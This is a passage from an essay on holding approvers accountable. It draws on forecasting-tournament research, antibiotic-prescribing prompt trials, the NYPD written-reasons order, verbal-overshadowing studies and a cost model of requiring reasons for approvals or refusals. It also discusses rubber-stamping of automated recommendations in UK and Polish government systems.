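| Accuracy | 0.277 | 63% |
| Accuracy and process | 0.297 | 61% |
| Process | 0.330 | 59% |
| Nothing | 0.411 | 55% |

The bottom row is the least reliable. Chang and colleagues did not randomly assign forecasters to the group without accountability. Its members joined through a different route, took no course and received no feedback. The missing course probably doesn't explain their poor scores, because another group that didn't take it but was held accountable for accuracy scored 0.269. But the comparison can't separate the effect of accountability from the effect of feedback.

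Forecasters were randomly assigned to outcome or process accountability, so the gap between those two is more trustworthy. It was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and smaller for individual forecasters than for the averaged forecasts. On one of the two measures of accuracy, it was within chance. Individuals under the two systems did about equally well on early questions, but those under outcome accountability did better on later ones. Chang and colleagues had expected process accountability to help at first, since it gives people rules to fall back on, but individuals showed no such early lead. Individuals under hybrid accountability were about as accurate as those under outcome accountability.

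Process accountability did better at spreading knowledge because the reasons written under it persuaded readers more often. Other forecasters who read the reasons changed their own forecast 10.6% of the time if the writer was accountable for process, 9.9% under hybrid accountability and 8.2% under outcome accountability. About 85% of these changes made the reader's forecast more accurate, and the average improvement was similar under all three. A thousand readings therefore led to roughly 90 improved forecasts under process accountability and roughly 70 under outcome accountability.

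### Why the tournament favoured results

Chang and colleagues think the tournament may have been unusually good for learning from results, because forecasters answered many questions of the same kind, each with a definite answer, and soon saw how they had done. World events also change in ways that a fixed set of guidelines can't fully cover. Chang and colleagues leave open whether their findings would hold where people have fewer chances to learn from feedback.

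Feedback alone can't explain the gap. Forecasters judged on process also learned how their questions turned out, although they received a detailed breakdown of their accuracy only at the end. The groups differed mainly in what they were trying to score well on. Chang and colleagues chose the activities in the process score because those activities had correlated with accuracy in the previous three years. But good forecasters may update often because they follow the news closely, and rewarding updates doesn't necessarily make anyone follow it. In all three groups, people who reported using the course's guidelines more were more accurate. The process group had the strongest incentive to report this, but it was the least accurate.

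This is a warning about scoring approvers on things that are easy to count, such as minutes spent on a plan or the length of the reasons. But the study tested only one version of process accountability, as Chang and colleagues acknowledge. Asking an approver how they checked the order of steps 4 and 5 is quite different from counting links.

Approvers also learn much less from results than forecasters do. Forecasts of 60% and 90% get different scores whatever happens, but an approver usually learns only that nothing went wrong, which is what happens after almost every approval, careful or careless. Forecasters find out the answer to every question, while an approver who refuses a plan never finds out whether it would have failed.

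### How long results take to expose a careless approver

Tetlock and Mellers point out that it is easy to be right about rare events, since anyone can forecast the summer weather in Phoenix, Arizona, by predicting no rain every day. Similarly, someone who approves every plan will usually be right if few plans are bad. Suppose that one plan in 200 is seriously bad, and that one bad plan in five causes visible harm when it goes ahead. An approver who reads nothing then causes, on average, one visible failure in every 1,000 approvals, or one every 50 working days at 20 approvals a day.

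Suppose that a careful approver has a catch rate of 80%. One bad plan in five gets past them, so they have one visible failure in every 5,000 approvals, or 250 working days, which is about a year. The company sees the following if plans are independent of each other and it traces every visible failure to the right approval:

| Working days | Approvals | Failures expected, reads nothing | Chance of a clean record, reads nothing | Failures expected, catches 80% | Chance of a clean record, catches 80% |
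|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 1 | 37% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 125 | 2,500 | 2.5 | 8% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 250 | 5,000 | 5 | 0.7% | 1 | 37% |
| 460 | 9,200 | 9.2 | 0.01% | 1.8 | 16% |

After ten weeks, more than a third of the approvers who read nothing have had no visible failures, while almost a fifth of the careful ones have had at least one. A company that dismissed people after their first visible failure would lose some good approvers and keep many bad ones. If it employed ten careful approvers, there would be an 86% chance that at least one had a visible failure during those ten weeks.

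If the company is willing to misjudge one careful approver in 20 and one careless approver in 20, it would need about 9,200 approvals from each person and would have to treat five or more visible failures as evidence of carelessness. Those approvals take 460 working days, or nearly two years. In that time, an approver who reads nothing lets through about 46 bad plans, about nine of which do visible harm.

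It takes much longer to recognise a mediocre approver. If the better approver catches only half of the bad plans, the same certainty requires about 31,400 approvals, or more than six years at the same pace. Few people stay in one job that long, and the plans would change in the meantime.

These figures depend on the assumptions. If bad plans were ten times as common, the two years would shrink to about nine weeks. But wherever visible failures are rare, an approver's record is weak evidence of whether they read the plans.

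### What this means for judging approvers

When failures are this rare, an organisation can't judge an individual by visible results. It has to look at how the approver examined the plan, preferably by asking questions that can be answered from that plan's details. It should also review some approvals before anyone knows how they turned out. Tetlock and Mellers note that a supervisor's own theory of the outcome can affect their judgment of the process. Knowing that a database was lost is likely to affect a reader's judgment in the same way. Reviewing only the approvals that ended badly would be outcome accountability, even if the organisation called it process accountability.

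Results are more useful for judging the procedure that all the approvers follow. Twenty approvers handling 20 plans a day reach 9,200 approvals in 23 working days. The company would expect about nine visible failures if none of them examined anything, and about two if they all caught 80% of the bad plans. It can tell these cases apart if it knows roughly how many bad plans arrive. Judging the procedure by results also offers some protection against ritual, because if databases keep disappearing while everyone completes the checklist, the checklist is evidently wrong. The company can then change the procedure without deciding whom to blame.

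The company could also get results sooner by having a specialist re-examine approved plans and count the bad ones, whether or not they did any harm. There are five times as many bad plans as visible failures, so the 460 days become 92. But the specialist would have to read about 1,800 plans for each approver, and at that point the company might as well have the specialist approve the plans.

Test plans take less effort. The company occasionally submits a plan that it knows to be bad, and makes sure that nobody can carry it out. An approver who reads nothing will approve two such plans out of two, while one who catches 80% of bad plans will approve both only 4% of the time. Telling a careless approver from one who catches half takes about five test plans. The approver gets a definite answer soon afterwards, much like the forecasters in the tournament, so this may be a form of outcome accountability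 that helps people learn. However, approvers may learn to recognise the tests, and the tests may not resemble the bad plans that actually arrive. Someone who refuses everything would also pass every test, so the company must also count the good plans that each approver turns down.

Hybrid accountability can combine these measures. Tetlock and Mellers describe a version from finance in which a firm limits how much risk its traders may take and rewards them for their returns within those limits. A trader who makes a lot of money by breaking the limits can still lose their job. An organization could likewise require approvers to check every irreversible step, whatever happens afterwards, and credit them for the bad plans they catch. Patil and colleagues caution that people with two conflicting goals often neglect one of them. The hybrid forecasters don't seem to have done so, since they were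 nearly as persuasive as the process group and individually about as accurate as the outcome group. But they received both halves of their score regularly. An approver who received a process score every month but saw a failure only once a year would probably give nearly all their attention to the process score.

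## What happens when reasons must be written down before acting

An organisation that wants to know how its approvers examined each plan usually asks them for a note, because it can't interview them all. Having to write the note may change the decision in at least four ways.

### Four ways that writing could change a decision

Writing takes effort, so if approving the database merge requires a paragraph and sending it back requires no writing, the approver has a small reason to send it back. This would be true even if the computer deleted the paragraph as soon as the approver finished it.

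Writing can also prompt people to look for reasons, much as imagining an unknown critic can. An approver who has to write why the merge is safe may reread the six steps to find a reason and notice the flaw.

Sometimes an approver finds that they have no reason to write down. For example, they may feel that a plan is fine, then realise while writing that the feeling rested on the word "backup" in the agent's summary. They now know that they haven't examined the plan, though they have learned nothing new about it.

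Finally, written reasons leave a record, so an approver who imagines the head of engineering reading the note may refuse anything that would look bad on paper, whether or not approving it would be a mistake.

| What writing does | Which actions people give up | When they give them up | If nobody could ever read the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds effort | Those they care least about | Often before reaching the form | Same effect |
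| Starts a search for reasons | Those that look wrong on a closer look | While writing | Similar effect |
| Exposes a lack of reasons | Those they can't justify in words | While writing | Similar effect |
| Leaves a record | Those that would look bad to a reader | Often before reaching the form | No effect |

Searching for reasons, and finding none, are forms of *deliberation*, in which the person thinks about the case and may see it differently afterwards. Effort and the record work by *deterrence*, which makes an action less appealing but needn't change what the person thinks of the case. Both can make the action rarer, but only deliberation can improve it, for example by leading the approver to swap steps 4 and 5.

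Requiring written reasons can reduce errors by making people think more carefully or by discouraging them from acting at all, so a fall in errors doesn't show which happened. Two things help tell them apart: whether people also gave up good actions, and what happened after the requirement was removed.

### A prompt for antibiotic prescriptions

The best-known trials of written reasons concern antibiotics. Viruses cause the vast majority of colds and similar infections, and antibiotics don't work against viruses. Clinicians often prescribe them anyway, which exposes patients to side effects and helps resistant bacteria spread. Persell, Friedberg and colleagues (2013) set out the plan for the main trial in *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*. They noted that education, feedback and financial incentives had generally cut prescribing by only about 10%, and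 suspected that many clinicians already knew the guidelines. They therefore designed measures that appeal to clinicians' self-image and their concern for what colleagues think.

One measure was a justification prompt in the electronic patient record:

1. A clinician enters a diagnosis that doesn't call for antibiotics, such as a cold, and orders an antibiotic.
2. An alert summarises the guideline for that diagnosis.
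3. A clinician who still wants to prescribe ticks a box and types a reason into an empty field. There are no ready-made reasons to choose from.
4. The alert warns that the reason will go into the patient's record, where other clinicians can see it. If the field stays empty, the record will read "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given".
5. If the clinician cancels the order, no reason is necessary and the record shows nothing.

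The alert did not appear for patients with certain chronic conditions to which the guidelines might not apply. It prompted for reasons for prescribing but not for withholding, which matters a good deal for approvers.

Persell and colleagues thought the guideline would remind clinicians what the profession expects, and that other clinicians might judge their written reasons. They also thought withholding the antibiotic would become the default, the option that requires no special action. People may stick with a default because it looks like a recommendation, because it is easier, or because they regret harmful actions more than harmful omissions.

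In *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016) tested the prompt and two other measures. *Suggested alternatives* showed a list of other treatments. *Peer comparison* sent clinicians regular emails comparing their rate of unnecessary prescribing with that of the best tenth of their colleagues. Anyone outside that tenth got the message "You are not a top performer."

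The researchers randomly assigned 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles, with 248 clinicians, to receive none, one, two or all three measures for 18 months. All the clinicians took a short course on the guidelines. The table gives the share of visits that ended in an antibiotic prescription when the diagnosis didn't call for one. The last column gives the fall with each measure minus the fall in the control practices, a calculation known as a *difference in differences*.

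| Measure | Start of trial | After 18 months | Fall beyond the controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (controls) | 24.1% | 13.1% | |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 points |
| Justification prompt | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 points |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 points |

Prescribing fell by 18 points with the prompt, but it also fell by 11 points in the control practices. The course, the knowledge of being in a study and a general trend may all have contributed to that. About three fifths of the fall would therefore probably have happened without the prompt. The remaining 7 points amount to one unnecessary prescription avoided in about 14 visits. Northwestern University's *Exploring Interventions to Reduce Antibiotic Overuse* (2017) reports a larger effect for the prompt and peer comparison, one prescription prevented for every eight patients. That is close to the sum of the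 two effects (12.2 points), so it shouldn't be credited to the prompt alone.

### What the prompt added

The prompt had a statistically clear effect, but the effect of writing is less clear because the prompt combined a reminder of the guideline, an interruption, a request for text and a warning about the record. The list of alternatives, which also appeared on the screen but didn't ask for text, had an effect of 5 points. That effect could have been due to chance, but the difference between it and the prompt's 7 points is too small to show that writing mattered.

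A better test would give some clinicians the same alert without the text field. Such designs exist in hospital laboratories. *Interventions to improve appropriateness of laboratory testing in the intensive care unit*, a review, distinguishes "hard stops", which block an order for a test, from "soft stops", which clinicians can override. Some soft stops require a written reason and others don't, so comparing them would isolate the effect of the writing.

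The antibiotic trial can't show whether clinicians reconsidered the case when they saw the prompt. The prescribing rate doesn't distinguish between cancelling an order at the prompt, which could be deliberation, and never placing one because the clinician knew the prompt was coming, which looks more like deterrence.

Clinicians could leave the justification field empty and still prescribe, but the record would then say that they had given no justification. If the effort of typing had been the main obstacle, many could have avoided it this way. Leaving the field empty mainly put their reputation at risk, which suggests that the record mattered, although an alert that interrupts work is a nuisance even to someone who types nothing.

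### A small trial that found no effect

Before the main trial, Persell, Doctor and colleagues (2016), in *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, tested the same three measures on 28 clinicians in one Chicago clinic. Half of the clinicians received the prompt, alone or with other measures. Over the year, unnecessary prescribing fell from 22.2% to 4.7% among those with the prompt and from 29.4% to 5.9% among those without it. After adjusting for the other measures and each clinician's earlier prescribing, the researchers estimated an odds ratio of 0.98, where 1 would mean that the prompt made no difference to the odds of an unnecessary prescription.

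This is weak evidence against the prompt because the result is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.42 to 2.29, so the prompt might have more than halved the odds or more than doubled them. Only 46 of the 889 visits that year ended in an unnecessary prescription, so there were few to prevent. The results for all respiratory infections combined, including those that sometimes need an antibiotic, are more informative because they cover 3,099 visits. The odds ratio for these was 1.05, with an interval from 0.80 to 1.39, so any benefit was probably modest.

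The fall in unnecessary prescribing among clinicians without the prompt is more interesting. Ten doctors in the same clinic had declined to take part, and their rate fell only from 35.3% to 28.6%. Persell and colleagues suspect an *observer effect*, in which people behave differently because they know someone is watching. The participants were a small group who knew researchers were studying their prescriptions. They had also taken the course and received up to $300 a month for taking part. They may have discussed the study with each other, but the doctors who declined could have done so too, and their prescribing changed little.

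If the observer effect explains much of the fall, being watched may have done most of what the prompt was meant to do. The result would then support accountability in general but count against the written reason in particular. However, the ten who declined may have been less interested in changing, even though their earlier prescribing rates did not differ from the participants' by more than chance.

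The pilot also provides some evidence on whether clinicians evaded the measures or withheld antibiotics from patients who needed them. Clinicians could have avoided the prompt by recording a more serious diagnosis, but the share of visits with diagnoses that never call for antibiotics rose slightly, from 26.0% to 28.7%. A physician checked the patients who returned within 30 days with a bacterial infection and found eight cases (0.31%) in which an antibiotic at the original visit might have helped. None of the eight patients died or had a long hospital stay, and the cases were spread evenly across the groups, but such a small trial could easily miss rare harm.

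### After the prompts stopped

When the main trial ended, the researchers switched off all three measures and followed the practices for another year. *Effect of Stopping Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing* (Infection Control Today, 2017) reports the results, though its figures for the end of the trial differ slightly from those in the table. In practices that had used the prompt, unnecessary prescribing rose from 6.1% to 10.2%, while in the control practices it fell from 14.2% to 11.8%. The gap shrank from 8.1 points to 1.6, small enough to be due to chance. In practices that had received peer comparison, unnecessary prescribing rose from 4.8% to 6.3%, still below the control rate.

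Both forms of deterrence predict this rebound, because without the text field clinicians no longer have to write a reason and colleagues have no entry to read. If the prompt had taught clinicians to think differently about colds, more of its effect should have lasted. However, clinicians may have deliberated only when prompted, and gone back to prescribing out of habit when the prompts stopped. The rebound is evidence against lasting learning, but it doesn't show that clinicians gave cases no thought while the prompts were in place.

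Peer comparison required no writing, and its effect lasted longer. According to Fierce Healthcare, the researchers suggested that it may have led clinicians to see careful prescribing as part of their professional identity. The prompt may have been less likely to do this because it dealt with one prescription at a time and gave clinicians no feedback on their overall prescribing. All the participants were volunteers from selected practices, so the effects may differ among less willing clinicians.

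### The same method on other decisions

*The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* (Wang and Groene, 2020) reviews 17 studies of attempts to change what doctors do. Only the main trial and the Chicago pilot tested a justification prompt for antibiotics. Wang and Groene classify the prompt as a change in how much effort an option takes, which fits the design but leaves out the written record. Across the review, the most consistent results came from changing the default option and from showing doctors what their colleagues do.

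The review also includes a trial that used justifications to try to increase prescribing. For two months, 96 doctors in 32 clinics either worked as usual or received a list of patients who qualified for a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. Doctors with the list had to choose whether to prescribe the drug and justify their choice, and some were also shown how their earlier prescribing compared with their peers'. The list with the justification raised prescribing by 4.1 percentage points (interval −0.8 to 13.1), so it may have had no effect. With the peer comparison added, the increase was 5.8 points (interval 0.9 to 13.5). Every doctor who had to justify a choice also had the list, so the trial gives little evidence about the effect of the justification itself.

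A larger trial tested the idea on care that often does older patients more harm than good. Rowe, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Examining primary care physician rationale for not following geriatric choosing wisely recommendations*, interviewed doctors who often gave such care about three decisions: prostate cancer tests for men 76 and over, urine tests for women 65 and over without symptoms, and intensive diabetes treatment for people 75 and over. Stephen Persell and a partly overlapping team then tried to reduce all three in a trial of 60 clinics, *Reducing Care Overuse in Older Patients Using Professional Norms and Accountability* (2024). Every clinic received brief training, and half also got alerts that stressed possible harms, conveyed professional norms and promoted accountability.

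After 18 months, the alerts had cut prostate tests by 8.7 per 100 patients a year, urine tests by 5.5 and excessive diabetes treatment by 1.4, all beyond the effect of training. However, very high blood sugar became slightly more common among patients whom doctors had previously overtreated for diabetes. Doctors may have cut some useful treatment along with the excess. The smaller effect on diabetes makes sense, because a doctor can skip a test without doing anything else, but reducing a long-standing treatment means changing something the patient may be happy with.

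### Police stops in New York

The clearest evidence about the record comes from the New York Police Department. Under its stop, question and frisk tactic, officers briefly detained people they suspected of a crime and sometimes searched them. In 2011 they recorded nearly 700,000 stops. *Modern Police Tactics, Police-Citizen Interactions, and the Prospects for Reform* (Mummolo 2018) examined the roughly 830,000 stops from 2008 to 2015 in which officers suspected illegal possession of a weapon. Before 2013, officers found a weapon, usually a knife, in about 3.5% of these stops.

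Officers already filled in a form of tick boxes and short fields for every stop, and the rules also told them to record details in their notebooks. On 5 March 2013 the chief of patrol ordered them to photocopy their narrative accounts of why they had stopped each person and give the copies to a supervisor after every shift. Lawyers suing the department argued that officers had often ignored the notebook rule, so for some the order probably meant more writing. But the main change was that supervisors would routinely receive the accounts.

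Unlike the clinicians, the officers wrote their reasons after acting, so any effect on the stop they described had to come from their knowing beforehand that they would have to account for it.

Mummolo estimated the effect with an *interrupted time series*, which looks for a sudden change at the moment when a rule takes effect. In simplified form, his model is

*weapon* = *α* + *τ* × *memo* + *s*(*d*) + *ε*

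The variable *weapon* is 1 if the stop produced a weapon and 0 otherwise, and *memo* is 1 for stops from 5 March 2013 onwards and 0 for earlier ones. The variable *d* is the number of days before or after the order, and *s*(*d*) is a line or curve fitted separately to the two periods, so that gradual trends don't count as an effect of the order. The constant *α* is the starting level and *ε* covers everything else. The number of interest is *τ*, the jump in the chance of finding a weapon on the day of the order.

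In eight versions of the model, *τ* ranged from 1.0 to 5.1 percentage points, and every estimate was statistically significant. Even the smallest estimate is large relative to the base rate of 3.5%. When Mummolo used only stops close to the order, most estimates were between about 1 and 5 points. None was negative, but some were no longer statistically significant because they were based on far fewer stops.

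The share of stops that found a weapon rose because officers made fewer stops but found about as many weapons. In the simplest comparison, of the 100 days before and after the order, daily weapon stops fell by 108 and daily finds rose by 0.4, give or take 0.8. If officers had dropped 108 stops at random, they would have found about 3.8 fewer weapons a day, given the usual find rate of 3.5%. They seem to have dropped the stops least likely to turn up a weapon. More flexible models estimate a fall of between 31 and 121 stops, though chance could explain some of these estimates, and their estimates of finds are too imprecise to confirm that officers dropped the least productive stops.

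### Why the timing supports a causal reading

Crime, staffing and public opinion all affect how police use stops, but they rarely change overnight. The order to justify stops in writing came one day after lawyers suing the department asked a court for this requirement, which they had sought for ten years. The lawyers didn't expect the department to agree, so officers are unlikely to have prepared for it. The chief of patrol testified that the timing was a coincidence and that he had modelled the order on one issued in part of Queens earlier that year. The lawyers called it a legal manoeuvre. Either way, a sudden change in stops after the order is hard to explain by other causes.

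In 2012, the year before the order, weapon stops fell sharply, possibly because supervisors had relaxed their demands for more stops, but the share that found a weapon hardly changed. Making fewer stops therefore didn't automatically lead officers to choose better ones. Something about the order made them more selective, and the interviews suggest it was the prospect of scrutiny. One officer recalled thinking, "They're really watching us now." Mummolo spoke to only six officers, and they didn't all agree, but scrutiny was a recurring theme.

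Officers might have improved their figures on paper without changing what they did. They could have recorded failed weapon stops under another crime, but stops for other suspected crimes also fell, and the rate of finding weapons in those stops stayed about the same. They could also have left some stops unreported. Mummolo considers this riskier for uniformed officers, because the people they stop can identify them and complain, and stops by uniformed officers showed nearly the same improvement. He can't completely rule out unreported stops.

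The study supports only short-term claims. The share of successful stops kept rising until the end of 2015, but by then the city had lost the lawsuit and had a new mayor and a new police commissioner. Officers found fewer weapons in later months and years, possibly in part because of a delayed effect of the order. Mummolo found no sudden rise in homicides. He also found no evidence that the order removed racial differences in how often officers found a weapon during stops, and some evidence that the improvement was larger in neighbourhoods with more white residents.

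This looks like deterrence. If officers had become better at recognising who carries a weapon, we might expect them to find more weapons, or at least as many from different stops. The simpler explanation is that they already knew which of their suspicions were weak and no longer acted on them. Like the intelligence analyst who becomes more reluctant to raise an alarm, they needed stronger grounds to act. The benefit was still considerable, since on the central estimates dozens fewer people were stopped each day, with no clear immediate loss.

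### When giving reasons makes a judgment worse

Deliberation can also do harm when people judge well but can't explain how. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had college students taste and rate five strawberry jams that trained tasters had already ranked. Some students first listed their reasons for liking or disliking each jam. The ratings of students who didn't list reasons agreed fairly well with the experts' rankings, with an average correlation of 0.55, compared with 0.11 for those who did. In a second experiment, students who analysed their reasons were less likely to choose the university courses that earlier students had rated highly.

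Wilson and Schooler argue that people come up with reasons that are easy to put into words, which may not be the ones behind their preference, and then adjust the preference to match. A student might like a jam but be able to describe only its lumps, and so lower the rating. Something similar happened in the dilution experiment, in which students who expected to explain their predictions treated a stranger's tennis playing as relevant.

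The jam experiment was small, and agreeing with experts is a debatable standard for what someone should like. Later studies found similar harm on questions with definite answers. Jamin Halberstadt and Gary Levine (1999) asked basketball fans to predict the results of tournament games, and those who first analysed their reasons picked fewer winners. John McMackin and Paul Slovic (2000) also found that giving reasons made people worse at judging advertisements, but it made them better at estimating uncertain facts. Their result suggests that whether reasons help depends on the kind of task.

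The closest thing to a large replication tested memory for faces. In 1990, Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler found that people who described a bank robber they had seen on film were less likely to pick him out of a line-up. More than 20 laboratories repeated the experiment for a report published in 2014. Correct identifications fell by about 16 percentage points when people wrote the description 20 minutes after the film and just before the line-up, and by about 4 points when they wrote it immediately after the film. The original study found a fall of about 25 points. Describing a face differs from justifying a choice, but both involve putting into words something that people normally judge without them.

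This harm should matter most for decisions that depend on a general impression or long practice, such as whether a design is attractive or a familiar machine sounds right. It should matter much less where someone can state the rule and check the facts. A clinician can explain in a sentence why a cold doesn't need an antibiotic, and an approver can explain just as briefly why nobody should delete a database before testing its backup. Most technical plans contain steps that people can explain this way.

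Some approvals fall in between. An engineer with 20 years of experience may feel uneasy about a merge without being able to say why. If they have to explain the unease, they may talk themselves out of it, as the students did with the jam. An organisation could let the engineer hold a plan until a colleague has looked at it, without first demanding a full explanation.

### Reasons owed for actions that were usually wrong

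In both the antibiotic trials and the police study, people had to give a reason for an action that was usually a mistake. The prompt appeared only when a clinician ordered an antibiotic for a diagnosis that didn't call for one, and it excluded many patients who might be exceptions. Officers had to account for stops, about 96% of which found nothing. In such cases, an organisation can do a lot of good just by making the action rarer.

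The same pressure on approvals could do a lot of harm. Suppose having to write reasons makes officers drop a third of their stops, and approvers a third of their approvals, at random. Out of 100 weapon stops, officers would drop about 32 that would have found nothing and one that would have found a weapon. Out of 100 plans, five of them bad, approvers would block about 32 good plans to stop one or two bad ones.

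The police officers did much better than random because they could already tell which suspicions were weak, and the clinicians had the guideline on the screen. Deterrence might make someone who approves plans without reading them approve fewer, but they still wouldn't know which to refuse. Written reasons can help such an approver only if writing them makes the approver examine the plan. The antibiotic trials and the police study provide little evidence that this would happen, because they measured what people did and not how closely they looked.

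## Whether reasons are required for approving, for refusing, or for both

Requiring a justification for a choice makes that choice take more effort. The antibiotic prompt made prescribing harder, since cancelling an order needed no reason. Many real systems instead make disagreement harder, so that an official can follow a machine's recommendation with one click but must write an explanation to depart from it.

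### A model of the approver's choice

Suppose an approver believes that a plan has probability *p* of being bad. Let *L* be the minutes of extra work they would accept to avoid passing a bad plan, and *D* the minutes they would accept to avoid blocking a good one. The consequences they want to avoid could include embarrassment, repair work or an argument with the proposer. Let *cA* be the minutes it takes to write reasons for approving, and *cR* the minutes for refusing.

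Approving costs *pL* + *cA* on average, because the approver pays *L* only if the plan turns out to be bad. Refusing costs (1 − *p*)*D* + *cR*. The approver prefers to approve when the first sum is smaller, which rearranges to

*p* < (*D* + *cR* − *cA*) / (*L* + *D*)

Suppose *L* = 190 and *D* = 10. With no written reasons, the approver approves any plan that looks less than 5% likely to be bad (10/200). If only refusals require reasons, and these take four minutes to write, the threshold rises to 7% (14/200). If only approvals require them, it falls to 3% (6/200). If both require reasons that take the same time to write, the threshold stays at 5%, however long that is.

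Suppose the approver's impressions sort 1,000 plans into four groups: 600 that look 1% likely to be bad, 200 that look 4% likely, 100 that look 6% likely and 100 that look 30% likely. If those impressions are right on average, 50 of the plans are bad.

| Who has to write reasons | Threshold | Bad plans stopped, out of 50 | Good plans refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, or everybody equally | 5% | 36 | 164 |
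| Only those who refuse | 7% | 30 | 70 |
| Only those who approve | 3% | 44 | 356 |

Requiring reasons for approvals raises the catch rate from 72% to 88% but more than doubles the number of good plans refused. Requiring reasons for refusals lowers both, by smaller amounts. If each bad plan approved loses 190 minutes and each good plan refused loses 10, the errors lose 4,300 minutes in the top row, 4,500 in the middle row and 4,700 in the bottom row, not counting time spent writing reasons.

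A one-sided rule makes things worse if the approver already weighs mistakes as the company would, but often they don't. Suppose the company loses the equivalent of 190 minutes from a bad plan, while the approver, who can share the blame, personally loses only 90. Without the rule, the approver accepts up to a 10/100, or 10%, chance that a plan is bad, which is twice what the company would want. Requiring a written reason that adds five minutes to each approval brings this threshold back to 5%. The best argument for requiring reasons only for approvals is that it corrects for approvers who don't bear the full consequences of their mistakes.

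The effect of requiring reasons depends on how long they take to write relative to the stakes. For a minor plan with *L* = 19 and *D* = 1, the threshold without reasons is again 5%, but four minutes of writing for each refusal raises it to 25%. Four minutes for each approval lowers it below zero, so the approver refuses even a plan they know to be good. For a plan with stakes ten times higher than in the first example, the same four minutes shift the threshold by only 0.2 of a percentage point. A uniform requirement therefore distorts trivial decisions the most and hardly affects serious ones, which is the opposite of what most organisations intend.

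### What the model leaves out

All three rows of the table use the same four groups of plans, so the approver's threshold changes but their judgment doesn't improve. The same is true of the intelligence analyst who dreads missing a real case. If the approver reads only the agent's summary and so puts the database merge in the 4% group, a 3% threshold stops the merge along with 192 good plans, but nobody has noticed that step 4 comes before step 5.

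The model can be extended to cover whether the approver would check the merge at all. Suppose a full check reveals for certain whether the merge is bad. If no written reasons are required, the approver's best option without checking is to approve, which loses an average of 7.6 minutes (4% of 190), so a check is worth making if it takes less time than that. Requiring four minutes of writing for each refusal barely lowers this limit, to 7.4 minutes. If approvals require the writing instead, the best option without checking is to refuse, which loses 9.6 minutes on average. A check would usually end in an approval, and so in four minutes of writing, so it is worth making only if it takes less than about 5.8 minutes. An approver facing a six-minute check would make it under either of the other rules, but would refuse the merge without checking if approvals required reasons.

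The result depends on the reasons being equally hard to write whether or not the approver has examined the plan. Suppose instead that the approver must state what protects the company if the irreversible step fails. This takes one minute for someone who has checked and eight for someone who has to make up an answer. The check is then worth making if it takes less than about 8.6 minutes. Requiring reasons for approval encourages examination only when examining the plan makes the reasons easier to write.

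The model also treats *cA* and *cR* as if the rule alone set them, but refusing usually takes time even without a rule. The proposer wants to know what was wrong and may argue, while people rarely ask for an explanation of an approval. If that conversation takes four minutes, an organisation with no justification requirement already has a 7% threshold, and requiring four minutes of reasons for approvals would only make approving take as long as refusing.

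A rule that requires reasons for both approving and refusing can still favor one of them. An approver can justify a refusal in half a minute by writing "Step 4 deletes the old database before step 5 tests the backup", but an honest explanation of why a plan has no such flaw has to cover every step. But an approver who is content to write "Reviewed, looks fine" can approve with almost no effort. The same rule can therefore make approving more work for a careful approver and refusing more work for a careless one.

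### Immigration recommendations at the Home Office

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend the next immigration action that officials should consider for a person. An official accepts or rejects each recommendation. In 2024, Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* described documents that the campaign group had obtained through freedom-of-information requests. According to the documents, officials had to explain a rejection but not an acceptance, and they had longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. Privacy International asks what would stop officials with heavy backlogs from rubberstamping the recommendations.

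The longer window for changing a rejection may matter as much as the explanation, because it gives others more time to persuade an official to approve, while an official who approves too quickly has less time to reconsider.

The *Decision notice* (2024) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection and freedom of information in the UK, records the Home Office's reply. The Home Office said that there were no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations, and that it encouraged staff to reject any they thought inappropriate. It added that accepting a recommendation did not set the action in motion, because staff still had to enter it in the main casework system. In terms of the model, accepting therefore takes effort too, but the effort is clerical and doesn't require the official to say why the action is right.

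The two sides also disagree about what the tool's recommendations affect. Privacy International points to training materials that mention deportations, bail conditions and the scheme for EU citizens settled in the UK. The Home Office says the tool only suggests which case a caseworker should take up next and doesn't recommend whether to grant or refuse an application or bail. The ICO accepted this account, but it was deciding whether the Home Office could withhold parts of the documents (it could), not how carefully officials reviewed recommendations. Privacy International gives no figure for how often officials reject a recommendation, so the documents establish an incentive to accept them but not whether it affects decisions.

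The dispute has since moved to data protection law. In August 2025 Privacy International complained to the regulator about IPIC and a second tool used to review electronic monitoring. In its summary, *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, the group argues that "design nudges" encourage caseworkers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny, and that human involvement may be so slight that some decisions legally count as fully automated. Computer Weekly reported that the Home Office could face a ban on unlawful use of the tools, but the group's page on the complaint still gave no outcome in May 2026. Chiusi's *Automated Discrimination* (2026), a report for the British campaign group Open Rights Group, still lists IPIC among the tools that the immigration system is trying out or using.

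### Sorting the unemployed in Poland

In May 2014 Poland's labour ministry introduced a scoring system in job centres that sorted unemployed people into three categories by their "readiness" to work, where they lived, disabilities and other data, according to Privacy International's *Poland profiles unemployed to determine access to job search assistance*. The category determined which kinds of help a person could get, such as training or an apprenticeship. The tool classed about a third of the unemployed as lacking "employment potential", which excluded them from most programmes. They had no way to appeal, according to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*.

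*Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) examines a system in which a computer assigned unemployed people to categories. Clerks were the remaining safeguard because they could change the category, but they had to justify a change and did not have to justify leaving the category alone. They changed it in fewer than one case in a hundred. Suggested explanations included lack of time, fear of how supervisors would react and a belief that the computer was objective.

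Lack of time is the only one of those explanations that is directly about the effort of writing. Fear of supervisors is about the record, and belief in the computer would lower *p*. An override rate below 1% fits all three, but it would also fit a tool that was nearly always right. Outsiders had trouble ruling that out. *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Do algorithms mislead?"), by Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, points out that restricted access to algorithms like this one makes their credibility hard to assess. The system's scoring rules became public only after a court judgment.

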